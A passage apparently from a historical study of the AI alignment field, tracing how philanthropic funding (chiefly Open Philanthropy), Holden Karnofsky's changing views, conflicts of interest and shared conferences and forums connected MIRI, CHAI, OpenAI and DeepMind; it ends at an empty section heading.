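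OpenAI began with pledges of $1 billion from a group that included Musk, Thiel and Altman, but by its own later account it raised only about $130 million in donations, less than $45 million of it from Musk. By that count, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, which also gave its director a seat on OpenAI's board, would be a little under a quarter of all donations. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it often hesitated to supply too large a share of an organisation's funding. It was comfortable with its share at OpenAI, which had other significant sources of revenue, but said this was less true of its other grantees in the field.

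In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Philanthropy soon became a minor part of OpenAI's finances.

Anthropic began as a company, but its first investors came largely from the circle already funding alignment research. Tallinn led its $124 million round, announced in May 2021. Moskovitz also invested, as did former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit with roots in effective altruism. In April 2022 Anthropic announced a further $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism. MIRI also lists his trading firm, Alameda Research, as a past donor of $132,226.

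An investment is weaker evidence of a shared belief than a donation, because an investor who thinks a company's founders exaggerate the risks can still expect to make money from it. Google's purchase of DeepMind therefore shows little about Google's view of existential risk. Tallinn and Moskovitz, however, were also giving money away to reduce the risks of AI, so profit was probably not their only reason for backing Anthropic.

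### How much did each lineage depend on the common funders in 2017?

The best single-year figures are MIRI's for 2017. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that the institute raised $5,849,500, which is within about $3,000 of the figure in its tax filing. Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million of this, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn helped to fund, gave $200,000. About 42 per cent of the total came in cryptocurrency, including $1.01 million from an anonymous donor and $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the digital currency platform Ethereum.

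Open Philanthropy therefore provided 21 per cent of MIRI's income that year, an amount equal to 59 per cent of the $2.1 million MIRI spent. The percentages differ so much because MIRI saved most of its income.

Neither figure shows what would have happened without the grant. Subtracting both Open Philanthropy's money and all the cryptocurrency leaves about $2.1 million, just enough to cover the year's spending. MIRI had 745 donors in 2017 and could have stayed the same size without its largest one, but it probably could not have grown as planned.

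MIRI's dependence on Open Philanthropy looks greater over a longer period. MIRI spent $28.1 million from 2016 to 2021, and Open Philanthropy's grants to it from 2016 to 2020 equal just over half of that.

CHAI's dependence was greater still. Spread evenly, the 2016 grant would have covered between 56 and 74 per cent of Russell's planned first-year budget. Calculating a precise share of actual spending would require the university's accounts. The estimate excludes the professors' salaries, which their universities paid. Russell would have kept his post and could have gone on writing about AI risk if Open Philanthropy had turned him down. But many of the places for the students and young researchers whom the center trained existed because of the grant.

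Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year. This was the largest of the three contributions in dollars, but OpenAI had other donors who could pay for its research. Christiano joined OpenAI's staff in 2017, so the same mix of donors supported his work from then on. DeepMind received nothing from Open Philanthropy.

| Lineage | Open Philanthropy's money per year, from 2017 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
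| MIRI | $1.25 million | 21% of 2017 income; 59% of 2017 spending |
| CHAI | $1.1 million | 56–74% of the planned first-year budget |
| Christiano, at OpenAI | indirect, through OpenAI | as for OpenAI |
| OpenAI | $10 million | just under a quarter of all donations, counting the full $30 million |
| DeepMind | none | 0% |

These percentages show where a donor had the power to select, but they don't measure how strongly the lineages' opinions were correlated. Open Philanthropy could largely decide whether CHAI existed as a center and how fast MIRI grew. It had no such power over DeepMind, so its grants can't be the reason DeepMind's founders were concerned about advanced AI.

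### How long did the concentration last?

MIRI became financially independent of Open Philanthropy in 2021. That spring it received cryptocurrency worth $15,592,829 from an anonymous donor and $4,378,159 from Buterin (MIRI, *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, 2021). The two gifts made up more than three-quarters of MIRI's contributions that year. The anonymous donor limited spending from its gift to $2.5 million a year through 2024, with the rest available from 2025.

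MIRI relied largely on these reserves afterwards. In 2023, for example, it spent $6.9 million and received $1.2 million in contributions. It held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*.

A new donor reduces the old donors' influence over an institute, but does not necessarily add an independent judgement of the risk. Buterin had already supported MIRI for years. If a donor learned about the danger from the institute he funds, his gift mostly shows that the institute persuaded him.

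Across the field, philanthropists supplied almost all the recorded grant money until 2020. Governments had given a little, such as DARPA's funding of Russell, but began spending heavily only in 2023. Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, and later £59 million to a separate research programme. Canada promised C$50 million over five years and Australia A$29.9 million over four. Including American and European programmes, government commitments recorded by mid-2026 total about $340 million. Open Philanthropy's annual totals for AI safety from 2015 to 2024 add up to about $305 million.

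This comparison is rough. Several of the government figures are announced budgets, and some of that money may not have reached researchers yet. The Open Philanthropy figure is only about $177 million if we add up its individually recorded grants instead of using its annual totals. Records are much more complete for recent years than for the 2010s, so part of the apparent growth comes from better record-keeping. Lists of grants also leave out what companies spend on their own safety staff, which makes philanthropy look more dominant in the early years than it was.

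The old and new sources also partly overlap. The US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on safe learning systems, announced in 2023, included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Public money came too late to give the four lineages a wider choice of funders while they were forming. Before 2021, public funding for work on catastrophic risk from AI was limited to small sums like Russell's, so most researchers who wanted to do this work had to persuade a philanthropist to fund it, join a company, or find time for it in a university job.

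## Who advised the largest funder?

Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy as it became the field's largest donor, and he designed it to give the opinions of a few people, including himself, great weight over what it funded. If he got his concern about AI from his grantees, his judgement adds less to theirs.

Karnofsky (2016) described his move from sceptic to advocate in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He posted it on 6 September, the day MIRI (2016) announced its first grant from Open Philanthropy. A longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, begins its account in 2007.

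### From sceptic to advocate

In 2007 Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which recommends charities. That year, people who would later join the effective altruism movement told them about Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Karnofsky immediately agreed that very powerful AI was possible in principle, that it could transform society, and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them and found almost nobody with relevant expertise. He guessed that experts had strong counterarguments he had not heard.

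In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He still did not think the institute was a good place to donate. His knowledge of the issue came from the rationalist community, through two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and conversations with the institute's president, Michael Vassar.

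In the comments under that post, he argued with a reader named Nick Beckstead about "Pascal's mugging", the demand that someone act on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but not if he had only heard a story and had no idea of the probability. Beckstead later worked at FHI and then at Open Philanthropy, where he was the main investigator for MIRI's 2016 grant.

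Two years later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, set out on LessWrong what he thought the experts' missing counterargument might be. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An advanced AI could work in the same way:

1. It calculates which action would best achieve a goal, given the data it has.
2. It displays the answer and the reasoning, and a person decides what to do.

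Karnofsky called this a tool. An agent performs the same first step but then carries out the action. He complained that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, although programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software and leave out the dangerous second step. He had discussed the idea the year before with Jaan Tallinn, the MIRI donor.

He also thought the institute's plan was reckless. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster at more than 90 per cent if the institute switched on a superintelligent agent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had first checked a formal argument that the agent's goals were safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He concluded that the institute's arguments would increase the risk of catastrophe if people accepted them, and that donors would probably help its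 mission more by withholding money. MIRI's most prominent sceptic therefore already believed that a superintelligent agent would probably be catastrophic, but he disagreed with the institute about what kind of AI people would build and what to do about it.

He began to doubt that the experts had a counterargument after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. According to his Open Philanthropy account, his friends' colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of seeming unserious for discussing it, but did not appear to have specific reasons to dismiss it. In June 2014, a few months into a first investigation of the field, he guessed that researchers were neglecting a problem they could reasonably work on and had no good reason for their confidence.

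The reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky read criticisms of the book, some by machine-learning researchers, and found none compelling. None of the researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

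Reports from FLI's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico then convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He did not treat the open letter that followed as an endorsement of Bostrom's argument.

He had also become less confident in tools. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. These reasons were technical, and he could have accepted them without trusting anyone at MIRI.

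His trust in effective altruists grew over the same years. Open Philanthropy applied its own criteria to a range of causes and chose several that effective altruists already favoured, including farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics. He also found that senior people at MIRI and FHI tried to show that the main scenarios were fairly likely, which could mean a probability of at least 1 per cent or at least 10 per cent, rather than relying on tiny probabilities as he had supposed. He singled out the reasoning of Carl Shulman, one of the people who had first made the case for AI risk to him.

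### What moved Karnofsky, and how much was it worth?

Russell was a leading AI researcher from outside MIRI's circle, a kind of supporter MIRI had lacked. Karnofsky in effect used him as an outside check on MIRI's argument. Open Philanthropy's money can't explain Russell's opinion, because he expressed it before receiving any. But his agreement was fully useful as a check only if he had reached it without help from MIRI or Bostrom, or would have noticed if they were wrong.

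The lack of counterarguments from other AI researchers is much weaker evidence. If the book's points were new to them, few had examined the argument, so their failure to refute it means little. Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. In 2012 he had counted the experts' silence against MIRI, but by 2015 he no longer did. This removed an objection but gave him no new reason to believe in the danger. His reasons for believing in it were the argument itself (whose basic logic he had accepted since 2007), his new view of machine learning, Russell's agreement, and greater trust in the people who had introduced him to the subject.

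MIRI also influenced the funder directly. In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy wrote that years of informal conversations with the institute had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and later to make it a priority. Open Philanthropy (2013) published a transcript of one of these conversations, from October 2013, in which Karnofsky presses Yudkowsky and MIRI's director on who is doing what.

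Karnofsky concluded from the experience that he should be slower to hold a lack of expert support against an argument, and should give more weight to arguments that the relevant effective altruists took seriously. He called effective altruism the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group", whose members could criticise its work as well as join in it. He was not simply deferring to them, since he still wanted to investigate an unusual idea thoroughly before spending money on it. Even so, a funder that looks to one movement both for ideas to investigate and for people to discuss them with is more likely to end up agreeing with it.

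He considered whether changes in his social circle had shifted his views, and judged this a "relatively minor" factor. He said that he shared a house with Beckstead and had heard more of the community's views through him. People can't easily measure such an influence on themselves, and his estimate is the only one available.

### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response and announced it in March 2017. Karnofsky would sit on OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended on this partnership, although it thought the money would probably do some good by itself.

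Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a company that did leading research, employed top researchers and was explicitly trying to build AI able to transform society. It thought such companies would be essential for making safety work respectable and for giving safety researchers somewhere to do it. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than organisations that only studied the risks. Because it believed nobody could plan well for events more than ten years away, it valued being able to respond to many possible futures more than supporting any one line of research.

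Open Philanthropy was drawn to the partnership with OpenAI partly because it expected productive discussions between organisations with shared values but "different starting assumptions and biases". It meant their views on openness: OpenAI had begun by emphasising that AI should be distributed broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought that institutions might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since published material closer to the second view, and by 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement between them. The two already agreed that advanced AI carried serious risks, and neither entered the partnership to test that belief. Open Philanthropy counted the concern of OpenAI's leaders in their favour.

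At the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed that OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were among its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had discussed the grant with its technical advisers and relied largely on their views when it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two companies that best fitted its description. It did not say who investigated the grant or whether Amodei and Christiano had recused themselves.

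Some effective altruists objected that an arrangement like this damages trust even if the decision was sound. They argued that if Open Philanthropy avoided every appearance of a conflict of interest, outsiders would not have to work out how suspicious each case was.

Hoffman attacked the grant itself in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He described it as the purchase of a board seat, for more than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to MIRI, FHI, FLI and CHAI combined. He thought a close competitor would push DeepMind to hurry, and that published research would help less careful groups catch up. Even if neither company's work was leading towards superintelligence, he argued, OpenAI would draw attention and talent away from groups working on the problem directly. Readers replied that DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had done much more than OpenAI to start a race in Asia, and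 that Facebook, Google Brain and others were already competing. Another reader thought people would take safety more seriously if an organisation doing impressive AI research proposed it.

Hoffman accepted the case for worrying about superintelligence, and he reported that nobody he had spoken to in the AI-risk community would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. Some people in the funder's circle were clearly willing to criticise its largest grant in public, and their disagreement was over what would reduce the danger.

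Open Philanthropy could defend its choice of advisers by pointing out that the field was tiny. It had found few people with the right background to assess MIRI's research, for example. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* also argues that refusing every grant involving a personal connection would mean passing over some of its best opportunities. These points reasonably answer a charge of favouritism, but the field's small size also makes agreement within it weaker evidence. If a funder can find only a few qualified advisers, and two of them work for its grantee and live with its own director, the funder, advisers and grantee can't count as three separate judges of the danger.

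### How critically did the advisers judge MIRI?

Open Philanthropy's advisers could be harsh about work from their own community. Before its 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent research and received four papers and one unpublished result. Two of four technical advisers (Amodei, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah) read each paper. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

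Open Philanthropy had asked for work by MIRI's newer staff, mainly to learn whether additional researchers would be useful. This choice also avoided older papers that Christiano might have helped to write.

The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for a paper on how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and instead gave $500,000 for one year.

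MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they had no time for long discussions with its staff. If that was right, their verdict is weak evidence about the research. Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better because he had thought about it the longest. He had also collaborated with MIRI, so his optimism could equally have come from familiarity with its way of thinking.

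In 2017 a favourable review led Open Philanthropy to increase its support. The review concerned logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy (2017) gave three qualifications for the reviewer: an interest in AI safety, a high rating from one of its close advisers, and an outstanding reputation in machine learning. The reputation came from the wider field, but the interest and the adviser's rating made it likely that the reviewer already shared some of the funder's concerns.

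Dewey remained unconvinced by MIRI's agenda, and in 2017 he published a post setting out his doubts. Yet in a fundraising appeal a few months after the 2016 grant, MIRI had cited him and Beckstead among the people outside the institute who had endorsed it as a good place to give.

The outside academics helped Open Philanthropy assess how much progress MIRI had made. Open Philanthropy's own staff and advisers judged whether that progress would make advanced AI safer, and nobody was assigned to decide whether advanced AI was dangerous. The staff and advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for drawing attention to the value alignment problem so early. The review is good evidence that the funder and its advisers judged MIRI's methods independently, but they already shared MIRI's concern about advanced AI when the review began.

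### What the public record leaves out

In August 2017, five months after announcing the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationship disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones from its website. It said that it had changed its mind about what was important to share, and that some disclosures seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. It kept a few because people had already discussed them in public or because readers needed them to understand the case for a grant. Investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships to the people who approved grants.

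The public record therefore understates the ties. A missing disclosure no longer means that a grant involved no personal relationship, and the few disclosures that remain are not a representative sample. The OpenAI case shows how close the ties could be, but outsiders can't tell from it how common they were.

Open Philanthropy's later *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* acknowledges that many staff members have close personal ties to the organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. At least once a year, grant investigators must update a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and other possible conflicts. Open Philanthropy's lawyers then decide what each conflict requires. The investigator may have to tell the people who approve the grant, accept an independent reviewer, or withdraw. Such rules can limit favouritism, but they do less to add an independent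 opinion about AI risk if the new reviewer comes from the same small field.

Some of the people involved in the OpenAI grant later reunited at Anthropic, which Dario and Daniela Amodei co-founded. Karnofsky joined in early 2025, according to *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July. He advised the company on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, and much of his work concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions Anthropic intends to take as its models become more capable.

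By then Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president and co-founder, and he told the interviewer he was "not exactly a neutral party". He said this had influenced his choice of job, because non-profits can offer neutrality and nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked. The interviewer put his family's stake in Anthropic in the tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the worry about bias "totally legitimate" and said people should examine his arguments rather than simply trust him.

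His stake in Anthropic is a reason to be cautious about what he now says about AI companies. But it can't explain why he came to believe in the danger, because he had changed his mind by early 2015, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The effective altruists and MIRI staff he had been arguing with for years had the best opportunity to influence him then.

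## Where did the lineages meet, publish and argue?

Many alignment researchers argued with one another on LessWrong, where Karnofsky also published his 2012 criticism of MIRI. They met in person at workshops and conferences run mainly by MIRI, FHI, FLI and CHAI. Regular contact could have led researchers to share the same assumptions, but it could also have exposed each lineage's ideas to the people best able to find mistakes in them.

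### Blogs and summits, 2006–2012

The economist Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning, in November 2006 with FHI's support. Yudkowsky was the other main writer. In 2008 the two argued there at length about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected slower progress spread across many firms and machines. In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays moved to a new site, LessWrong, where any reader could register, post and vote on other people's contributions.

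Christiano wrote on LessWrong, and DeepMind's Shane Legg answered a user's questions about AI risk there in 2011. Many readers sympathised with MIRI, but Karnofsky's criticism of it became one of the site's highest-rated posts.

MIRI's Singularity Summits, which ended in 2012, were public lectures. Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 summit, the year they co-founded DeepMind. MIRI also invited people who disagreed with it, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who told the 2007 audience to expect gradual change.

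### MIRI's research workshops

In November 2012 MIRI began inviting mathematicians and computer scientists to workshops of about a week on its problems. Christiano attended the first, which led to a paper he wrote with Yudkowsky and others.

A logician could enjoy these problems without worrying about AI, but MIRI hoped that some guests would become interested in the larger argument. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's director says that technical research got much more traction with academics than strategic research did. He was also involving some workshop participants with Bostrom's forthcoming *Superintelligence* so that they would think about strategy too. The workshops could therefore use mathematical puzzles to introduce people to the case for AI risk, as presented by its advocates.

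MIRI planned to spend part of its 2015 FLI award on more workshops, according to its *Grants and fundraisers*. It ran two in one month of 2016. According to MIRI (2016), one was a decision-theory meeting for staff and long-time collaborators, and the other was a machine-learning meeting on subjects such as limiting an AI's side effects.

MIRI's summer fellowship was openly a way to train people. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes a 16-day programme with 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors. It began with a four-day retreat with the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity from the rationalist community that teaches reasoning techniques, followed by two days on MIRI's research agenda. MIRI had gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the previous year's programme. Programmes like this mostly added people to MIRI's own lineage, and the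 other three lineages met MIRI more often at events on broader subjects.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The first such event was FLI's conference in San Juan on 2–5 January 2015, which Tallinn and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped to pay for. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists DeepMind's three founders and Stuart Russell on the 11-member scientific committee. Yudkowsky, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares and Christiano attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI that December. People from all four future lineages therefore met before OpenAI or CHAI existed.

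Most of the programme dealt with subjects other than catastrophe. Of the 17 speakers, only Russell and Hassabis belonged to one of the lineages, and many of the others discussed jobs, law or how soon human-level AI might arrive. Sunday afternoon, however, was about an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI improves itself. Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave talks, and Legg, Yudkowsky, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and the novelist Vernor Vinge joined them for the discussion. Five of those eight led a lineage, funded one or directed FHI.

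Reports from the conference helped to convince Karnofsky that AI researchers had no hidden counterargument to the case for danger. The organisers had not filled the most relevant session with people likely to object, although nearly 80 people attended, Hanson was on another panel, and sceptics could have spoken up. The organisers also barred the press and forbade participants to share anyone's remarks without permission. Outsiders could read some of the slides but could not judge how strongly anyone had argued against the danger.

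FLI published its open letter shortly afterwards, as the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported. FLI's grant competition followed within weeks, and MIRI soon cited the letter's accompanying research agenda to explain its own work. The agenda was formally published as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell went on to lead CHAI, Dewey was an FHI researcher who later ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, and Tegmark was a co-founder of FLI.

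### The 2016 colloquium, counted

In May 2016 ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford for a week-long workshop on controlling AI, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI and FHI then held a 22-day colloquium in MIRI's new offices in Berkeley. More than 50 people from 25 institutions came, with about 15 present on a typical day. The programme in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* makes it possible to count the speakers:

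| Group in mid-2016 | Speakers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch | 2 |
| CHAI (launched that August) | Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2 |
| Christiano | Paul Christiano | 1 |
| Industry safety teams | none | 0 |
| FHI | Stuart Armstrong, Jan Leike | 2 |
| Others | Albrecht, Altosaar, Babcock, Ermon, Everitt, Fern, Rossi, Selman, Steunebrink, Wellman | 10 |

Five of the 17 speakers, or 29 per cent, came from the four lineages. Including FHI's two speakers would raise the share to 41 per cent. These figures exclude Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who opened a weekend workshop.

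On these figures, the colloquium drew many speakers from outside the lineages. But at least five of the ten speakers in the last row were working on projects that had won money in FLI's 2015 competition, so they had already had contact with the network. Others said little about the danger. Jaan Altosaar, for example, spoke about making a common method of approximating probabilities less sensitive to its starting values. Speakers like him were independent of the lineages, but they didn't offer a second opinion on whether advanced AI could be catastrophic.

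Affiliations also changed quickly. Seven months later, the programme of another conference listed Christiano under OpenAI, Leike under both FHI and DeepMind, and Critch under both MIRI and CHAI. The lineages would have six speakers if Leike were counted with DeepMind.

The talks show how the lineages influenced each other while disagreeing. Hadfield-Menell presented CHAI's alternative to MIRI's treatment of the off switch in MIRI's building, and used MIRI's word "corrigible" in the title of his talk. MIRI reports that his talk and the paper on CHAI's cooperative game "inspired lots of interest and discussion". Leike and Tom Everitt of the Australian National University led further study of the game. Other participants discussed corrigibility in CHAI's terms, as a question of the value of new information.

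The participants also began building test environments for safety problems such as interruption, for use with OpenAI's software for training learning systems. Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah, Christiano and Taylor contributed ideas. According to MIRI, the colloquium started conversations between researchers who had never met or had only talked remotely. The lineages had therefore developed some of their methods separately before these meetings, although several of their leaders already knew one another.

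### Taking safety to machine-learning conferences

The colloquium ended just before the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic meetings, opened in New York. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, also an adviser to Open Philanthropy, ran a one-day workshop there called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists MIRI's Critch and Taylor, Dietterich, and academics from Stanford and Cambridge among his co-organisers.

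Anyone could submit a paper. Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), the call for papers, went to a general machine-learning mailing list and invited papers on how a system could cope with unfamiliar inputs, adapt to a changed environment, and let people monitor it. It mentioned self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, and said AI should be beneficial "in the long run". It did not mention superintelligence or extinction. This wording attracted researchers who could criticise the technical work, but gave them no reason to discuss whether AI threatened humanity.

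A second workshop, held in December at the conference then called NIPS, featured 29 papers. CHAI's Hadfield-Menell helped to organise it. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* records another edition, held in 2017.

In 2019 DeepMind's Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, co-organised a similar event at another academic conference, ICLR. She wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) that one of its main aims was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. She still saw them as separate communities four years after the Puerto Rico conference. The speakers included Hadfield-Menell and two researchers from Google Brain, according to *SafeML ICLR 2019* (2019).

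### Asilomar and CHAI's workshops

FLI's second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, began with a workshop for its grant winners. Sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Krakovna's *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI* (2017) presents Russell's and Christiano's methods side by side, as two ways of teaching machines what people value. In Russell's method the machine learned from human actions, while Christiano's aimed to reduce the human feedback a machine needed. By then people could describe rival lineages as parts of one research programme.

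The schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) includes a "red-team" panel with Amodei, Leike, Yudkowsky, Percy Liang of Stanford and the engineer Eric Drexler. The panelists discussed what could go wrong with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like breadth of ability.

More doubters spoke at the main conference. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research and a critic of the case for catastrophic risk, gave a talk and then joined a panel with Hassabis and CHAI's Anca Dragan. Andrew Ng of Baidu, who had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, spoke on a panel about jobs. FLI posted videos of most sessions, so outsiders could follow this conference much more closely than the one in Puerto Rico.

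The best-known result was the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. Groups at the conference discussed what they "could all agree on", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January 2017 Newsletter* (2017). FLI kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of the attendees supported, which removed whatever the sceptics strongly opposed. Under the principle on catastrophic risks, for instance, precautions should be in proportion to the risks' expected impact, and someone who thinks the risk is negligible can accept that. More than 1,500 people had signed by the end of the month, according to CSER (2017), but we can't tell from their signatures how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

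CHAI held its first annual workshop that May. Rice's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the second to 28–29 April 2018. More than 150 professors, students, industry researchers and policymakers took part online in the fifth, in June 2021 (CHAI, 2021). CHAI planned to invite about 250 people to Asilomar for the tenth, in June 2026. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) says that participants could not attribute remarks to the people who made them.

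CHAI and MIRI also brought their junior researchers together. CHAI (2018) lists five participants from CHAI, seven from MIRI and one with no affiliation at a weekend workshop that August, the second of its kind. Some students therefore heard about both approaches before settling on either.

### From MIRI's forum to the Alignment Forum

MIRI publicly launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in March 2015 (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Timelines Wiki dates it to 2014, probably because invited members were already using it then. Many of these members came from LessWrong or from a closed email group on decision theory.

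Only members invited by the administrators could post directly. Anyone else could submit a link to work published elsewhere, and the link became public after two members had "liked" it. A newcomer who submitted several good pieces could expect an invitation. Patrick LaVictoire's post *Welcome, new contributors!* also declared existential risk and general advances in machine learning off-topic unless they bore directly on MIRI's research. Critics could therefore point out a flawed proof, but had to go elsewhere to argue that AI was not dangerous.

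In 2018 LessWrong's developers replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum with the AI Alignment Forum. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, published that July, Raymond Arnold called agent foundations "one particular paradigm" and said researchers in other paradigms should be in touch with one another. MIRI helped to build the new site and move the old posts to it. Some of the new forum's money came from funders the lineages already shared. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an effective altruist grant programme and Open Philanthropy's Nick Beckstead supported it.

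The new forum worked like this:

1. A member's post appeared on both the Alignment Forum and LessWrong.
2. Anyone with a LessWrong account could reply on LessWrong, but only members could reply directly on the Alignment Forum.
3. A member could promote a good post or comment from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum. Its author could then vote there too.
4. Each site kept its own score, called karma, and the Alignment Forum displayed only its own.

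The Alignment Forum's separate score was meant to reflect technical researchers' opinions more closely than LessWrong's did. One LessWrong user complained about the "explicit status stratification" this created. Outsiders could always reply to a member in public, but they needed an insider's approval before their reply appeared on the forum.

*Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) marked the full launch on 29 October with three introductory series of posts, one each from MIRI, Christiano and Rohin Shah of CHAI. A survey asked 34 early users to rate how much they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 to 5. Theory typical of MIRI or CHAI scored 4.4 and machine-learning work typical of OpenAI or DeepMind scored 4.2, so the lineages seem to have been interested in one another's research. Forecasts about AI with no special relevance to alignment scored only 2.2.

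The forum had 50 to 100 full members at its launch and about the same number three years later. By then several hundred researchers had contributed roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021). From August 2021 non-members could submit work directly and expect a decision within three days. To become a member, a candidate still needed several existing members to be excited about their work, and doing alignment research professionally was not enough. A board with representatives from the main alignment organisations oversaw major decisions.

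Such rules keep the discussion at an expert level, but they also let people with similar views choose who joins them. By 2021 the forum recommended four series to beginners, none of them by someone who doubted that advanced AI was dangerous. One reader later commented that this list was the first clear advice they had found, and that they had taken it "quite seriously/literally".

### Christiano's blog and the Alignment Newsletter

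Christiano published many of his ideas on his own blog, including his case for prosaic alignment. There he could revise a proposal in public as people objected, without waiting for a journal. He later collected many of these posts in an introductory series on the Alignment Forum, where researchers from the other lineages could read them.

Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, while he was a doctoral student at CHAI. It summarised new papers and blog posts from all the lineages, usually with his own opinion, which could be critical. Researchers could use it to follow work they would not have read in full. It also gave Shah considerable influence over what the field noticed. He later moved to DeepMind.

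### What did they argue about?

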